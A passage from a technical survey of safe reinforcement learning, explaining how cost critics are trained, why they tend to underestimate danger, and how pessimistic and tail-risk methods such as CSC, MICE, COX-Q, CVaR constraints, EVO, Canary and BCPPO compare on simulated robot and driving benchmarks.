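With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL delivered the load without a collision in 35.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 7.0 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian, a multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian. With three obstacles, the figures were 3.5 and 2.2 per cent. In a traffic-control task, both methods nearly eliminated congestion above the limit, but SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many trips as the unconstrained method, compared with 43 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

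The division of cost may not explain the whole gain. SafeDiSTL counts only increases in the worst violation as cost, whereas the competing methods count violations at every step. The MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline also resets its multipliers whenever it starts to update another agent, which discards the memory the method normally relies on. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the influence measure records how much an action mattered but not in which direction. A robot that pulls the load away from the obstacle can therefore receive as large a share of the cost as one that pushes it closer.

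## How cost critics are fitted and where they err

Every update rule described so far treats the cost advantage as known, but in practice it comes from a neural network trained on a limited number of collisions.

### The regression

Cost critics are fitted by regression, which reduces the average squared difference between the network's prediction and a target. The ideal target is the expected future cost, but it is unknown, so algorithms use one of two substitutes.

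The critic's training target can be either the observed cost-to-go, which is the discounted sum of costs from that step to the end of the episode, or one step of cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state, c + γV_C(s′). Suppose γ is 0.99, a robot incurs a cost of 1, the critic predicts 5 for the next state, and the observed cost-to-go is 9. The first target is 9 and the second is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. Choosing between them involves the same trade-off between noise and critic error that κ controls in GAE. Adding the GAE advantage estimate to the old prediction gives a blend of the two targets.

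CPO and PPO-Lagrangian fit their critics to data from the current policy and then discard the data. Off-policy algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. COX-Q, which Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, introduced, keeps about a million steps in most of its experiments. The cost-to-go recorded in such a buffer reflects the behaviour of older policies, so off-policy critics use a one-step target for state-action pairs:

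c + γQ_C(s′, a′), where a′ is an action the current policy would take in s′

The recorded cost c remains valid whichever policy chose the action, and the next action a′ reflects the current policy's behaviour. *Safety Modulation* (2025) computes the critic's target using the policy's own action probabilities, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses the action with the best estimate.

One-step targets shift whenever the critic changes, which can make training unstable. Off-policy algorithms therefore calculate them with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic. In COX-Q, each update moves the copy 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current critic, so halving the gap between them takes about 140 updates. If the policy suddenly becomes more dangerous, the targets stay too low for a while.

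The reward and cost critics can be separate networks or share most of their layers. MICE, the algorithm from *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, keeps them separate. COX-Q shares the main network in its driving tasks and adds separate output layers for reward and cost. Sharing saves computation and lets the cost predictions use features learned from the more frequent reward signal. But the reward loss may dominate the training of the shared layers, so that they fail to learn features that matter only for cost.

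### A discounted critic and an undiscounted limit

The usual limit of 25 applies to the undiscounted sum of costs in an episode, whereas the critic predicts a discounted sum. On-policy multiplier methods can avoid the mismatch by setting λ from the measured episode cost and using the critic only for the cost advantage. Off-policy methods usually compare the limit with the critic's predictions, so they have to convert the limit to a discounted one first.

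*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) turns a limit per step into a limit on the discounted total by dividing it by 1 − γ. For an episode of T steps, Li and colleagues use

discounted limit = episode limit × (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, an episode cost limit of 25 becomes a discounted limit of 2.5. Applying 25 directly to the discounted total would allow a cost of 1 on every fourth step, or 250 per episode.

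The conversion assumes that costs arrive evenly. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 on each of its first 25 steps, the discounted total from the start is 22, almost nine times the converted limit. If the same 25 costs begin at step 300, the total is 1.1, less than half the limit. Off-policy methods reduce this problem by averaging the predictions over states from the whole episode. A cost raises the predictions for roughly the hundred states before it, whether it occurs at step 300 or step 800. However, the buffer also contains states that only older policies visited.

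### Why costs are harder to learn than rewards

A navigating robot typically receives a small reward whenever it makes progress, but most of its steps have no cost. Suppose one visit in a hundred to some state leads to a cost of 10 and the others lead to none. The correct prediction is 0.1, which has a mean squared error of 0.99, while always predicting zero has an error of 1.00. Learning that the state is dangerous therefore reduces the loss there by only 1 per cent, and larger errors elsewhere can easily prevent the network from learning it.

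Costs also become rarer as the policy improves. If the policy fails in one episode out of a hundred, a batch of 20 episodes contains no failure 82 per cent of the time. An on-policy critic then trains only on zero costs, and its predictions for dangerous states may drift downwards. A replay buffer keeps old failures for longer, until new data replace them.

Costs are also hard to fit because they often jump at a boundary. A robot incurs a cost one centimetre inside a hazard area but none one centimetre outside it. Neural networks tend to smooth such jumps. *CACTO-BIC* (2026) shows this in a one-dimensional control problem, where the critic turned a sudden change in value into a slope and was wrong on both sides of the jump. The problem didn't involve safety, but the same smoothing at the edge of a hazard would make a cost critic underestimate the cost just inside and overestimate it just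 outside.

In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies on recorded episodes in which only the first unsafe step had a cost. These sparse costs led the critic to predict almost no cost anywhere else, even in states already dangerously close to another vehicle.

Their remedy is to spread the cost over earlier steps. A second network reads the episode step by step and predicts its total cost, and each step receives the change in that prediction. If the prediction is 0.1 after the first step, 0.1 after the second and 0.4 after the third, and the fourth step is unsafe, the four costs are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. They still add up to 1, so the expected total for any policy stays the same. (This holds for plain sums. A discounted critic gives more weight to the costs that have moved forward.)

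On highway driving and a robot-arm task, this cut violation rates to roughly a fifth, with no statistically significant loss of return. The comparison used only a few training runs per method, so it could have missed a modest loss. The new costs also mark situations that tend to precede a violation, not necessarily the actions that caused it.

### Why the errors favour danger

Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 2, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is correct on average, but the smaller of the two averages 1.5, because it is 1 in three cases out of four and 3 in the other. With five such actions, the smallest estimate averages 1.06. A policy that favors low predicted cost therefore tends to choose actions that look safer than they are because their costs are underestimated.

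The one-step target then passes the error on to earlier states. If the selection lowers every target by 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the errors add up to about 1 unit, which is 40 per cent of the converted limit of 2.5.

Reward critics have the opposite problem, because a policy that seeks high predicted reward favours overestimates. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that cost estimates need to be more accurate than reward estimates. A reward critic whose values are all far too high is still useful if it ranks the actions correctly. A cost critic's values must also be accurate if the algorithm compares them with a limit. If the true discounted cost is 3 and the critic predicts 2, a limit of 2.5 appears to be met, and λ falls when it should rise.

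Wu and colleagues measured this bias in SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the off-policy algorithm SAC. They ran the current policy for 100 episodes to estimate its true cost and found that the critic severely underestimated it on both example tasks and that the policy satisfied the constraints poorly. "Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration" reports the same for CPO and for the PID version of the multiplier method, using 1,000 episodes for each comparison.

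The selection argument explains the off-policy result better than the on-policy ones. CPO's critic predicts the average cost from a state under the current policy, and its target doesn't involve choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost. Slow learning from sparse costs could also keep the predictions too low.

### Several critics, and a correction for the average error

One remedy is to train several critics and use a high estimate. Wu and colleagues add k standard deviations to the average prediction. If four critics predict 1, 2, 2 and 3, the estimate is 2.4 with k = 0.5 and 3.4 with k = 2. The added margin is largest where the critics disagree most, which is usually where they have little data.

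*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and calculates each target from the larger of two randomly drawn predictions. In the example with two actions, suppose two critics with independent errors evaluate both actions and the algorithm keeps the larger estimate for each action. The smaller of the two kept estimates then averages 2.1, slightly above the true cost of 2. If both critics always make the same error, the average stays at 1.5.

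Critics that train on the same data tend to make similar errors. The MICE paper tested the PID method with two cost critics, using the larger prediction, and found that the underestimation shrank but didn't disappear. It attributes the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two networks.

*SGPC* corrects the average error directly. It compares the critic's mean prediction with the mean discounted cost measured in the current epoch. If the prediction is 3 and the measured cost is 5, it adds 2 to every prediction before checking whether an action exceeds the limit. The two averages cover different states and remaining episode lengths, so the correction is only a heuristic. Adding the same amount to every prediction also can't fix a critic that predicts too low near hazards and too high elsewhere.

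### Conservative safety critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the pessimism into the loss. Like SQRL's safety critic, theirs learns the probability of failure from a 0-or-1 label. To the usual squared error they add

α × ( average Q_C for recorded actions − average Q_C for the current policy's actions )

Minimising this term raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the data. If the policy still acts as it did when it collected the data, the two averages cancel. The critic therefore becomes more pessimistic as the policy moves towards actions it has rarely tried, and α scales this pessimism.

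The method, CSC, uses the critic in the policy gradient and as a filter. In the gradient, the overestimated cost advantage replaces the ordinary one in a constraint like CPO's, which is handled with a Lagrange multiplier. The filter samples 100 actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Choosing the smallest of 100 noisy estimates is an extreme case of the selection that causes underestimation, so the filter increases the need for a loss that pushes estimates upward.

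Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car had to navigate around traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or, in a second version, without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They set the limit on the failure probability at 3 per cent and compared CSC with an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, a filter based on several critics, and CPO.

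CSC had up to 50 per cent fewer failures during training than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and the filter with several critics also came close to zero failures eventually, but much later than CSC. Stricter limits reduced failures further but slowed task learning. Even with a limit of zero, the robots failed quite often at first, because a critic trained on few failures can't yet detect danger. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

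### MICE: remembering where the costs were

CSC raises the estimates for unfamiliar actions. MICE raises them near places where the policy has recently incurred a cost. It stores those states in a memory, finds the ten stored states closest to the current one and calculates an intrinsic cost from their distances:

c_I = √( Σ ξ / (distance² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001

A stored state identical to the current one contributes 1 to the sum, one at a distance of 0.1 contributes 0.09, and one at a distance of 1 contributes 0.001. Ten stored states at a distance of 0.1 therefore give an intrinsic cost of about 0.95, before the algorithm rescales it. The critic's target becomes

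c + βc_I + γQ_C(s′, a′)

Too large a β would make the robot avoid whole regions, so MICE compares the critic's predictions with the discounted costs of recent episodes. It raises β when the predictions are too low and lowers it when they are too high. It also multiplies β by γⁿ at the n-th update so that the critic converges to the true cost. With γ = 0.99, this factor is below 0.01 after 500 updates, so the protection fades even if the critic still underestimates costs.

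The main experiments covered eight tasks, each with a cost limit of 25, six seeds and ten million steps per run. The point robot and the car each did the goal and circle tasks, and four other robots ran under a speed limit. The competing methods were the PID multiplier, the projection method CUP, and Saute and Simmer, which both add the remaining safety budget to the state.

MICE stayed within the limit throughout training on all four speed-limit tasks. It matched Saute and Simmer on safety and earned more reward. On the navigation tasks, it had far fewer violations than the competing methods and similar or higher returns. In the half-cheetah task, the PID method earned more reward than MICE but exceeded the limit. The paper describes its cost curves as discounted totals. If that is accurate, a limit of 25 is about ten times looser here than in most Safety Gymnasium results.

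Another test supports using a memory. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the return, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3 did. A constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous states alike, so it doesn't help the policy tell them apart.

### COX-Q: dropping the lowest estimates and limiting exploration

COX-Q combines a pessimistic critic with a limit on risky exploration. Each of its five cost critics predicts quantiles instead of a single average. These are points spread evenly through the distribution of possible total costs. The algorithm pools and sorts the quantiles from all five critics, then drops some of the lowest before calculating the target. If the pooled values were 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7, their average would be 2, and dropping one zero would raise it to 2.5. Changing the number dropped adjusts the pessimism in small steps.

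Off-policy algorithms often explore by shifting the policy's action towards one that might bring more reward. COX-Q limits the size of this shift. If the predicted cost is 0.3 below the cost limit and rises by 0.2 per unit of shift, the shift can be at most 1.5 units. If the predicted cost already exceeds the limit, COX-Q allows only shifts that don't raise the predicted cost. These safeguards rely on the critic's predictions, so they offer little protection early in training.

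Li and colleagues first tested COX-Q on four robots with a speed limit, using ten seeds. The cost of the trained policies soon fell to almost zero, while the cost during data collection stayed near or below the limit. Every competing method that explored optimistically exceeded the limit on at least one task.

The five navigation tasks had a cost limit of 10 per episode. COX-Q dropped no quantiles in these tasks, because dropping them can slow learning when costs and goal rewards are sparse. Its returns matched or exceeded those of four off-policy methods. Early in training, the critic underestimated costs and the robots exceeded the limit, but the critic's error shrank towards zero as training continued. The exploration rule made little difference, since reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10 per cent of early steps. Li and colleagues conclude that biased cost estimates are the main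 obstacle in tasks with sparse costs.

The third test was simulated driving among other vehicles, with a cost limit of nearly zero. The table shows collisions and then timeouts in 2,000 test runs per scenario. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds. The last column gives the total number of collisions and departures from the road during training in all three scenarios.

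| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 331 / 0 | 183 / 0 | 195 / 0 | 14,179 |
| SAC-Lag | 194 / 2 | 33 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 186 / 1 | 23 / 1 | 36 / 17 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 97 / 887 | 18 / 12 | 28 / 86 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 21 / 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had about half as many test collisions as CAL, the method by Wu and colleagues, but 16 per cent more unsafe events in training. Even limited exploration therefore made training less safe. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

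### When a critic is too pessimistic

In the overtaking scenario, ORAC and COX-Q had almost the same number of collisions, but ORAC's car timed out in 44 per cent of runs. Both used the same type of quantile critic in this test, so the difference comes from how they explored. Judged by collisions alone, the two policies would look equally good. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in reach-avoid tasks, where several competing methods kept costs low by staying in safe areas and never reaching the target.

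Overestimates of cost are also harder to correct than underestimates. When a critic underestimates an action's cost, the policy tries the action and produces data that correct the estimate, but the policy avoids actions whose cost is overestimated, so those errors can persist. An upper estimate of cost shrinks the set of policies that appear to meet the limit and may exclude the best policy.

CAL is designed to recover some of this loss by increasing the weight on cost when the upper estimate exceeds the limit and reducing the weight when the estimate is below the limit. This keeps the policy close to the limit, where it collects more data, so the critics' estimates move closer together and the safety margin narrows. On two example tasks with six seeds, cost and return fluctuated much less than with the upper estimate alone.

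The right amount of pessimism also depends on how often the critic trains. CAL originally made 20 updates for each new step of data, in experiments where the cost was a graded signal such as the robot's speed. Li and colleagues found that this setting quickly made policies too cautious when the cost was either 0 or 1, so they reduced it to one update per step. *Safety Modulation* adds a penalty on the size of the critic to the loss, which discourages overestimates of future cost.

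## Critics for rare, very costly episodes

Suppose policy A incurs a cost of 20 in every episode, while policy B incurs no cost in 90% of episodes and 150 in the other 10%. Both policies satisfy a limit of 25 on mean cost, and B looks safer because its mean is only 15. A failure-probability critic would register B's bad episodes, but it would count totals of 26 and 150 as the same failure. A tail critic estimates how costly the worst episodes are.

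### Value at risk, CVaR and spectral risk

The value at risk (VaR) at level ε is the smallest amount that an episode's total cost C exceeds with probability at most ε:

VaR_ε = min{ x : P(C > x) ≤ ε }

Keeping the value at risk (VaR_ε) within a limit d means that at most a fraction ε of episodes cost more than d. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes.

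| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 15 |
| VaR, ε = 0.1 | 20 | 0 |
| VaR, ε = 0.05 | 20 | 150 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 20 | 150 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 20 | 75 |
| Half mean, half CVaR of the worst tenth | 20 | 82.5 |

B's VaR at ε = 0.1 is zero because exactly one episode in ten has any cost. It would still be zero if that episode cost 15,000, whereas the CVaR would rise to 15,000. A CVaR limit is also stricter than a VaR limit of the same value. If the worst tenth of episodes average no more than 25, then at most a tenth can exceed 25, but the reverse doesn't hold.

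Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR. Each is a weighted average of the possible costs, sorted from lowest to highest, with weights that never fall as the cost rises. Equal weights give the mean. CVaR puts a weight of 1/ε on the worst fraction ε of costs and none on the rest. The last row of the table is a spectral measure that mixes the mean and CVaR, so it still responds to cost in ordinary episodes.

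### Learning a distribution of cost

To estimate a tail, the critic has to predict a distribution of future cost instead of one number. WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), published in 2021, assumes this distribution is Gaussian, so its critic predicts only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The CVaR of the worst tenth is then μ + 1.75σ, and the policy update penalises this value instead of the Q_C that an ordinary off-policy method would penalise. If two actions have the same mean cost, the policy therefore moves towards the one whose cost varies less.

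The formula's weakness is that it assumes costs follow a Gaussian distribution. For Policy B, which has a standard deviation of 45, it gives a CVaR of 94 when the true value is 150. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports a much larger error for trained policies on two robot tasks. The cost limit was typically five or six standard deviations above the mean, so violations would be almost impossible if costs were Gaussian. The actual violation rates were about 30,000 times the Gaussian prediction on one task and two million times on the other.

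A 2023 version of WCSAC predicts quantiles instead. The 0.9 quantile is the cost that 90 per cent of outcomes stay below, and a network can learn it with the quantile loss. If u is the target minus the prediction, then

loss = τu when u is positive, and (1 − τ)|u| when u is negative

With τ = 0.9, a prediction that is one unit too low has a loss of 0.9, and one that is a unit too high has a loss of 0.1. The prediction settles where 10 per cent of the outcomes lie above it, because their stronger upward pull then balances the weaker downward pull of the other 90 per cent. The target is the cost of the present step plus a discounted quantile of the prediction for the next state. Averaging the highest quantiles gives the CVaR. (COX-Q also has quantile critics, but it uses them to offset underestimates of the mean.)

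### Why tail risk does not add up step by step

The mean cost from a state is the mean cost of the next step plus the average of the mean costs from the states that follow. CVaR does not follow this rule. Suppose policy B's first step leads to a state with no further cost with probability 0.9, and to a state with a certain cost of 150 with probability 0.1. The probability-weighted average of the two states' CVaRs is 15, but the CVaR at the start is 150.

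Recomputing the CVaR at every step would give the right answer here, but it can be far too pessimistic. If each of two steps independently costs 100 with probability 0.1, taking the CVaR of the worst tenth at each step gives 100 per step, or 200 in total. Both steps incur the cost in only 1% of episodes, and the true CVaR of the worst tenth of episodes is 110. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, describe the general problem as time inconsistency, meaning that actions that look best for the tail from a later state may not be best for the tail of the whole episode.

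The usual repair starts from another way of writing CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR_ε = min over η of { η + E[ max(0, C − η) ] / ε }

For a fixed threshold η, the critic only has to predict how far the episode's total will end up above η. This depends on the cost so far, y, so the algorithm adds y to the state:

V(s, y) = E[ V(s′, y + c) ], with V = max(0, y − η) at the end of the episode

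This is an ordinary recursion, and subtracting the state value from the action value gives the risk advantage. An outer loop adjusts η. If later costs are discounted, the state must also include the current discount factor.

The policy, like the critic, must take y as an input. Suppose η is 100, and near the end of an episode the robot can take a detour that always costs 10 or a short cut that costs 30 one time in ten. With no cost so far, neither route can bring the total to 100, so the choice doesn't affect the tail. With 90 already incurred at the same location, the detour ends at exactly 100 and the short cut has an expected excess of 2, so the detour is better.

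SRCPO (Kim et al., 2024) applied this approach to limits on spectral risk. A spectral measure needs a risk function instead of the single threshold η, and SRCPO learns that function's parameters by gradient steps while it trains the policy. Moghimi and Ku point out that this can take a lot of computation, and they calculate the function directly from the critic's quantiles.

The probability that the total cost exceeds d follows a similar recursion. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, track the remaining budget b, which starts at d and falls by each cost incurred. The probability of violating the limit from a given state and budget is the average of that probability one step later, and it is 1 once b is negative. They round the budget down and each cost up, which errs towards caution. For problems with finitely many states and actions,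 they prove that the amount of data needed for an accurate return scales with the accuracy and the horizon as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and that certifying safety near the limit requires a separate, additional amount. The proof assumes a solver for the planning problem, which may itself be computationally very hard.

### Safe Langevin SAC

The SL-SAC algorithm in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses a quantile critic. Its policy update maximises the reward estimate minus λ times the critic's CVaR, plus SAC's usual bonus for varied actions. SL-SAC adjusts λ using the CVaR of recent episodes' measured costs. WCSAC uses the critic's own estimate of the tail, so a critic that underestimates the tail early in training also keeps the penalty too low. Keswani and colleagues prove that the critic's error in CVaR is at most its typical quantile error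 divided by √ε, where ε is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages. This multiplies the quantile error by 3.2 for the worst tenth and by 10 for the worst hundredth.

SL-SAC's state does not include the cost accumulated so far in the episode. Its policy update therefore penalises the tail of the remaining cost from each recorded state rather than the tail of the whole episode's cost, although λ is adjusted according to whole-episode cost. The "Langevin" in its name refers to random noise used in training the reward critics. Applying the same noise to the cost critic made its quantile estimates unstable.

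The experiments used ten Safety Gymnasium tasks, a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 30 test episodes per run. The competing methods were SAC and TD3, another off-policy algorithm, each with a standard or a PID multiplier, and the quantile version of WCSAC. Each cell shows return, then mean cost.

| Task | SL-SAC | WCSAC | SAC with PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 3,104 / 3.6 | 2,846 / 10.6 | 1,823 / 4.6 |
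| Hopper velocity | 1,293 / 12.5 | 1,040 / 15.4 | 997 / 48.5 |
| Car goal | 22.2 / 10.1 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 23.9 / 21.5 |
| Point circle | 46.7 / 19.2 | 36.4 / 10.7 | 62.1 / 12.8 |

SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven of the ten tasks, including one tie. Among the methods within the cost limit, it had the highest return on four velocity tasks and no navigation tasks. These average costs don't show whether the worst episodes became less costly. In a separate test, smaller values of ε reduced the average cost during training with little effect on return, while ε = 1, which is the ordinary mean, often left the cost at or above the limit. In simulated driving, every method, including SL-SAC, stayed above the limit of 0.1 per episode.

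### Extreme value policy optimisation

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a conference in 2025, models only the tail. Its algorithm, EVO, collects the episodes whose cost is above the average and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. Extreme value theory shows that exceedances over a high enough threshold approach this family of distributions for a wide range of costs. EVO then adds a quantile of the fitted distribution to CPO's constraint as a safety margin:

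forecast mean cost + margin ≤ d

margin = (σ/ξ) · ( (1 − p)^(−ξ) − 1 )

Here σ is the fitted scale, ξ measures how heavy the tail is, and p is the share of above-average episodes that the margin should cover. With σ = 4, ξ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the margin is 11.7, so a limit of 25 allows a mean of 13.3. With the same scale but a lighter tail (ξ close to zero), the margin is 9.2 and the permitted mean is 15.8. If 40 per cent of episodes cost more than the average, the mean plus the margin is roughly the VaR at ε = 0.04.

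This constraint still uses the ordinary cost advantage. EVO lowers the effective limit when the costs of past episodes had a heavy tail, but the gradient doesn't distinguish an action that adds a little cost to every episode from one that raises the mean cost through a rare disaster. EVO also replays samples with extreme rewards or costs more often, and performance fell without this step.

The paper proves that a large enough margin keeps the mean cost within the limit after every update. The margin would have to cover CPO's worst-case error, which is often larger than the limit at practical settings, so the proof doesn't explain the results.

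EVO ran on four navigation and four velocity tasks with a limit of 25, six seeds and ten million steps. The main competing methods were CPO, WCSAC, Saute and Simmer. According to the learning curves, EVO soon reached the limit on the navigation tasks and then stayed below it, with returns comparable to CPO's. WCSAC exceeded the limit on the car's circle task and on half-cheetah. The paper also divides each method's average return by its rate of violations during training, plus a small constant. EVO scored highest on seven tasks by this measure and just below Saute on the swimmer. Its lead was large on the point robot's goal task (0.275 against 0.192 for the next method) and small on the car's circle task (0.237 against 0.229). The paper doesn't report the CVaR of the final policies.

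Fitting the tail added about eight seconds to a training run of nearly 12 hours, and 20 samples were enough in the main experiments. The fit can be poor when extreme costs are only slightly higher than normal ones.

### A bound from the mean and the variance

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* limits the probability that an episode costs more than d, without assuming any shape for the distribution. Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability using only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The bound is at most ε when

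μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ d

For ε = 0.1 the square root is 3. Policy B then scores 15 + 3 × 45 = 150, the same as its CVaR, because an all-or-nothing cost is the inequality's worst case. For ε = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the limit must lie seven standard deviations above the mean, compared with about two for a Gaussian cost.

The variance requires the average of C², which the method, called Canary, rewrites as a sum over steps. Without discounting, each step contributes c² + 2yc, where y is again the cost so far. If an episode has costs of 3 and then 4, the contributions are 9 and 16 + 24 = 40, which add up to 49, the square of the total cost, 7. A second cost critic can therefore learn the expected square from states that include y. Its advantages enter a trust-region update like CPO's. If no permitted step can bring the mean within its limit, a recovery step lowers only the mean. If the mean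 is within its limit but no permitted step can satisfy the Cantelli condition, the recovery step works toward that condition.

The argument for using moments is that their estimates draw on more episodes. In a batch of 100 episodes with ε = 0.02, a CVaR estimate depends on the two worst episodes, whereas the mean and variance use every episode that has any cost. This advantage disappears when costs of any size are as rare as violations.

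The experiments used an ant with a limited battery, a point robot avoiding hazards, and a small grid with icy squares. They allowed at most 2 per cent of episodes to exceed the limit. Each figure is an average over the second half of training and 30 seeds. CVaR-CPO and CPPO are versions of CPO and PPO with a limit on CVaR. For CPO, each episode over the limit had a cost of 1.

| Method | Ant: return | Over limit | Point: return | Over limit | Ice: return | Over limit |
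|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 81 | 0.2% | 4.0 | 1.1% | 0.67 | 1.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | 123 | 3.8% | 6.4 | 1.5% | 0.93 | 2.0% |
| CPPO | 48 | 4.8% | 7.3 | 4.5% | 1.00 | 35.4% |
| CPO | 203 | 3.0% | 12.1 | 6.0% | 0.96 | 4.1% |
| PPO, no limit | 1,321 | 69.4% | 69.0 | 51.2% | 1.00 | 30.8% |

Canary was the only method whose average violation rate was clearly below 2 per cent on all three tasks, and at least 87 per cent of its runs met the requirement on each. However, its return on the ant task was only 40 per cent of CPO's and 6 per cent of PPO's. On the point task, CVaR-CPO had the same share of safe runs as Canary and a higher average return, though its returns varied widely between seeds.

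Canary was safe on the two robot tasks because Cantelli's inequality is loose, even though no run there satisfied the Cantelli condition. On the ant task, for example, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean instead of the required 7, but only 0.2 per cent of episodes exceeded it.

### BCPPO: disagreement among cost critics

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, take the view that rare events also leave some actions with little data, and that cost critics will disagree about those actions. BCPPO trains five cost critics, each on a different random selection of samples, and computes the standard deviation of their predictions. It then adds a multiple of this disagreement to the cost advantage:

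normalised A_R − λ · normalised( A_C + k × disagreement )

CAL also uses disagreement among cost critics, but to raise the cost estimate itself. BCPPO leaves the critics and the estimate unchanged and applies the penalty only in the policy update. A PID multiplier sets λ from the mean cost.

The constant k comes from Louis Bachelier's 1900 formula for option prices, which gives the expected amount by which a Gaussian quantity exceeds a reference level. BCPPO sets the reference level from the critics' mean and spread, so the formula reduces to k times the spread. With the default settings, k is about 0.002, so a spread of 10 units adds only 0.02 to the cost advantage before normalisation.

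Disagreement measures how uncertain the critics' estimates of the mean cost are, not how much the cost varies between episodes. If all five critics correctly estimate policy B's mean cost as 15, the disagreement penalty is nearly zero, even though B's CVaR is 150. Hou and colleagues state that the penalty is neither a tail probability nor a safety guarantee, but they did show that it responds to missing data. When they removed one region of the training data and retrained the critics, disagreement identified that region better than when they removed the same amount of data elsewhere.

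They also tested how the penalty affects a single update. They made two copies of each of nine saved policies, then updated one with the penalty and one without, using the same data in the same order. In the five cases where λ was above zero, the penalty lowered the relative probability of actions with more disagreement. The rank correlation was weak, at −0.12, but negative in all five. A check by ordinary linear regression was inconclusive. In the four cases with λ = 0, the copies stayed identical because λ also multiplies the penalty. The test establishes the direction of one update, but it doesn't show that training with the penalty leads to a final policy with a lower CVaR.

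In their main comparison, Hou and colleagues tested their method against six others on five tasks, with five seeds and a million steps per run. They replaced the usual costs with a small cost for large actions plus an occasional spike. They tested each policy on 20 episodes, so the CVaR of the worst 5 per cent is the cost of the most costly episode. Each cell shows the return, then this CVaR in cost per step. The CPPO results come from their own version of that method.

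| Task | BCPPO | CPPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 17.4 / 0.17 | 17.1 / 0.05 | 18.8 / 2.01 | 25.1 / 1.70 |
| Button | 15.3 / 0.25 | 14.2 / 0.28 | 14.8 / 1.35 | 20.4 / 1.46 |
| Push | 0.72 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 1.33 | 0.31 / 1.46 |
| Hopper | 773 / 0.013 | 607 / 0.009 | 3,498 / 0.099 | 2,341 / 0.015 |
| Ant | 1,287 / 0.16 | 910 / 0.07 | 3,943 / 0.54 | 4,574 / 0.75 |

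No other method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task. This is a modest standard, because a method can meet it with a poor return as long as its CVaR is low. On the hopper, for example, CPO's return was three times BCPPO's, with almost the same CVaR. BCPPO's clearest success was on Push, where it had the highest return and the lowest CVaR of all seven methods.

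The penalty may explain little of this. On the ant, λ was above zero in only 0.1 per cent of the recorded updates, so the penalty was almost always off. When it was removed in shorter runs, CVaR rose on push, return fell on button, and both got worse on the hopper, though with large differences between seeds. The results support measuring tail costs, because 18 of the 175 final policies met the limit on mean cost but exceeded it in their worst episode.

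### Risk per step instead of per episode

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, avoid the problem of tails that don't add up by applying the risk measure to single steps. Optimised certainty equivalents are a family of measures that, like the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, include an adjustable threshold t. CVaR is one member. For a step with cost or speed v, the training reward becomes

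r − λ( t + max(0, v − t)/ε )

apart from a constant that depends on the limit. Every step has its own penalty, so ordinary PPO can maximise the total without a special critic and without the cost so far. An outer loop adjusts λ and t, but each adjustment calls for a nearly optimal policy at the current values, which makes training slow.

The method controls the cost of the worst steps rather than the worst episodes. Suppose policy B runs for ten episodes of 1,000 steps, and its cost of 150 comes from 150 steps in one episode, each with a cost of 1. Then 1.5 per cent of all steps have a cost, and the worst tenth of steps average 0.15. A policy with 15 such steps in every episode has the same average. When the cost of a step is always 0 or 1, and the fraction of steps with a cost of 1 is below ε, the CVaR per step is the mean divided by ε, so limiting it amounts to limiting the mean. For a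 graded quantity such as speed, CVaR adds something to a limit on the mean, because it penalises going far too fast more than going slightly too fast.

Lee and colleagues compared the method with unconstrained PPO on four tasks with the point robot, with small random disturbances to every action.

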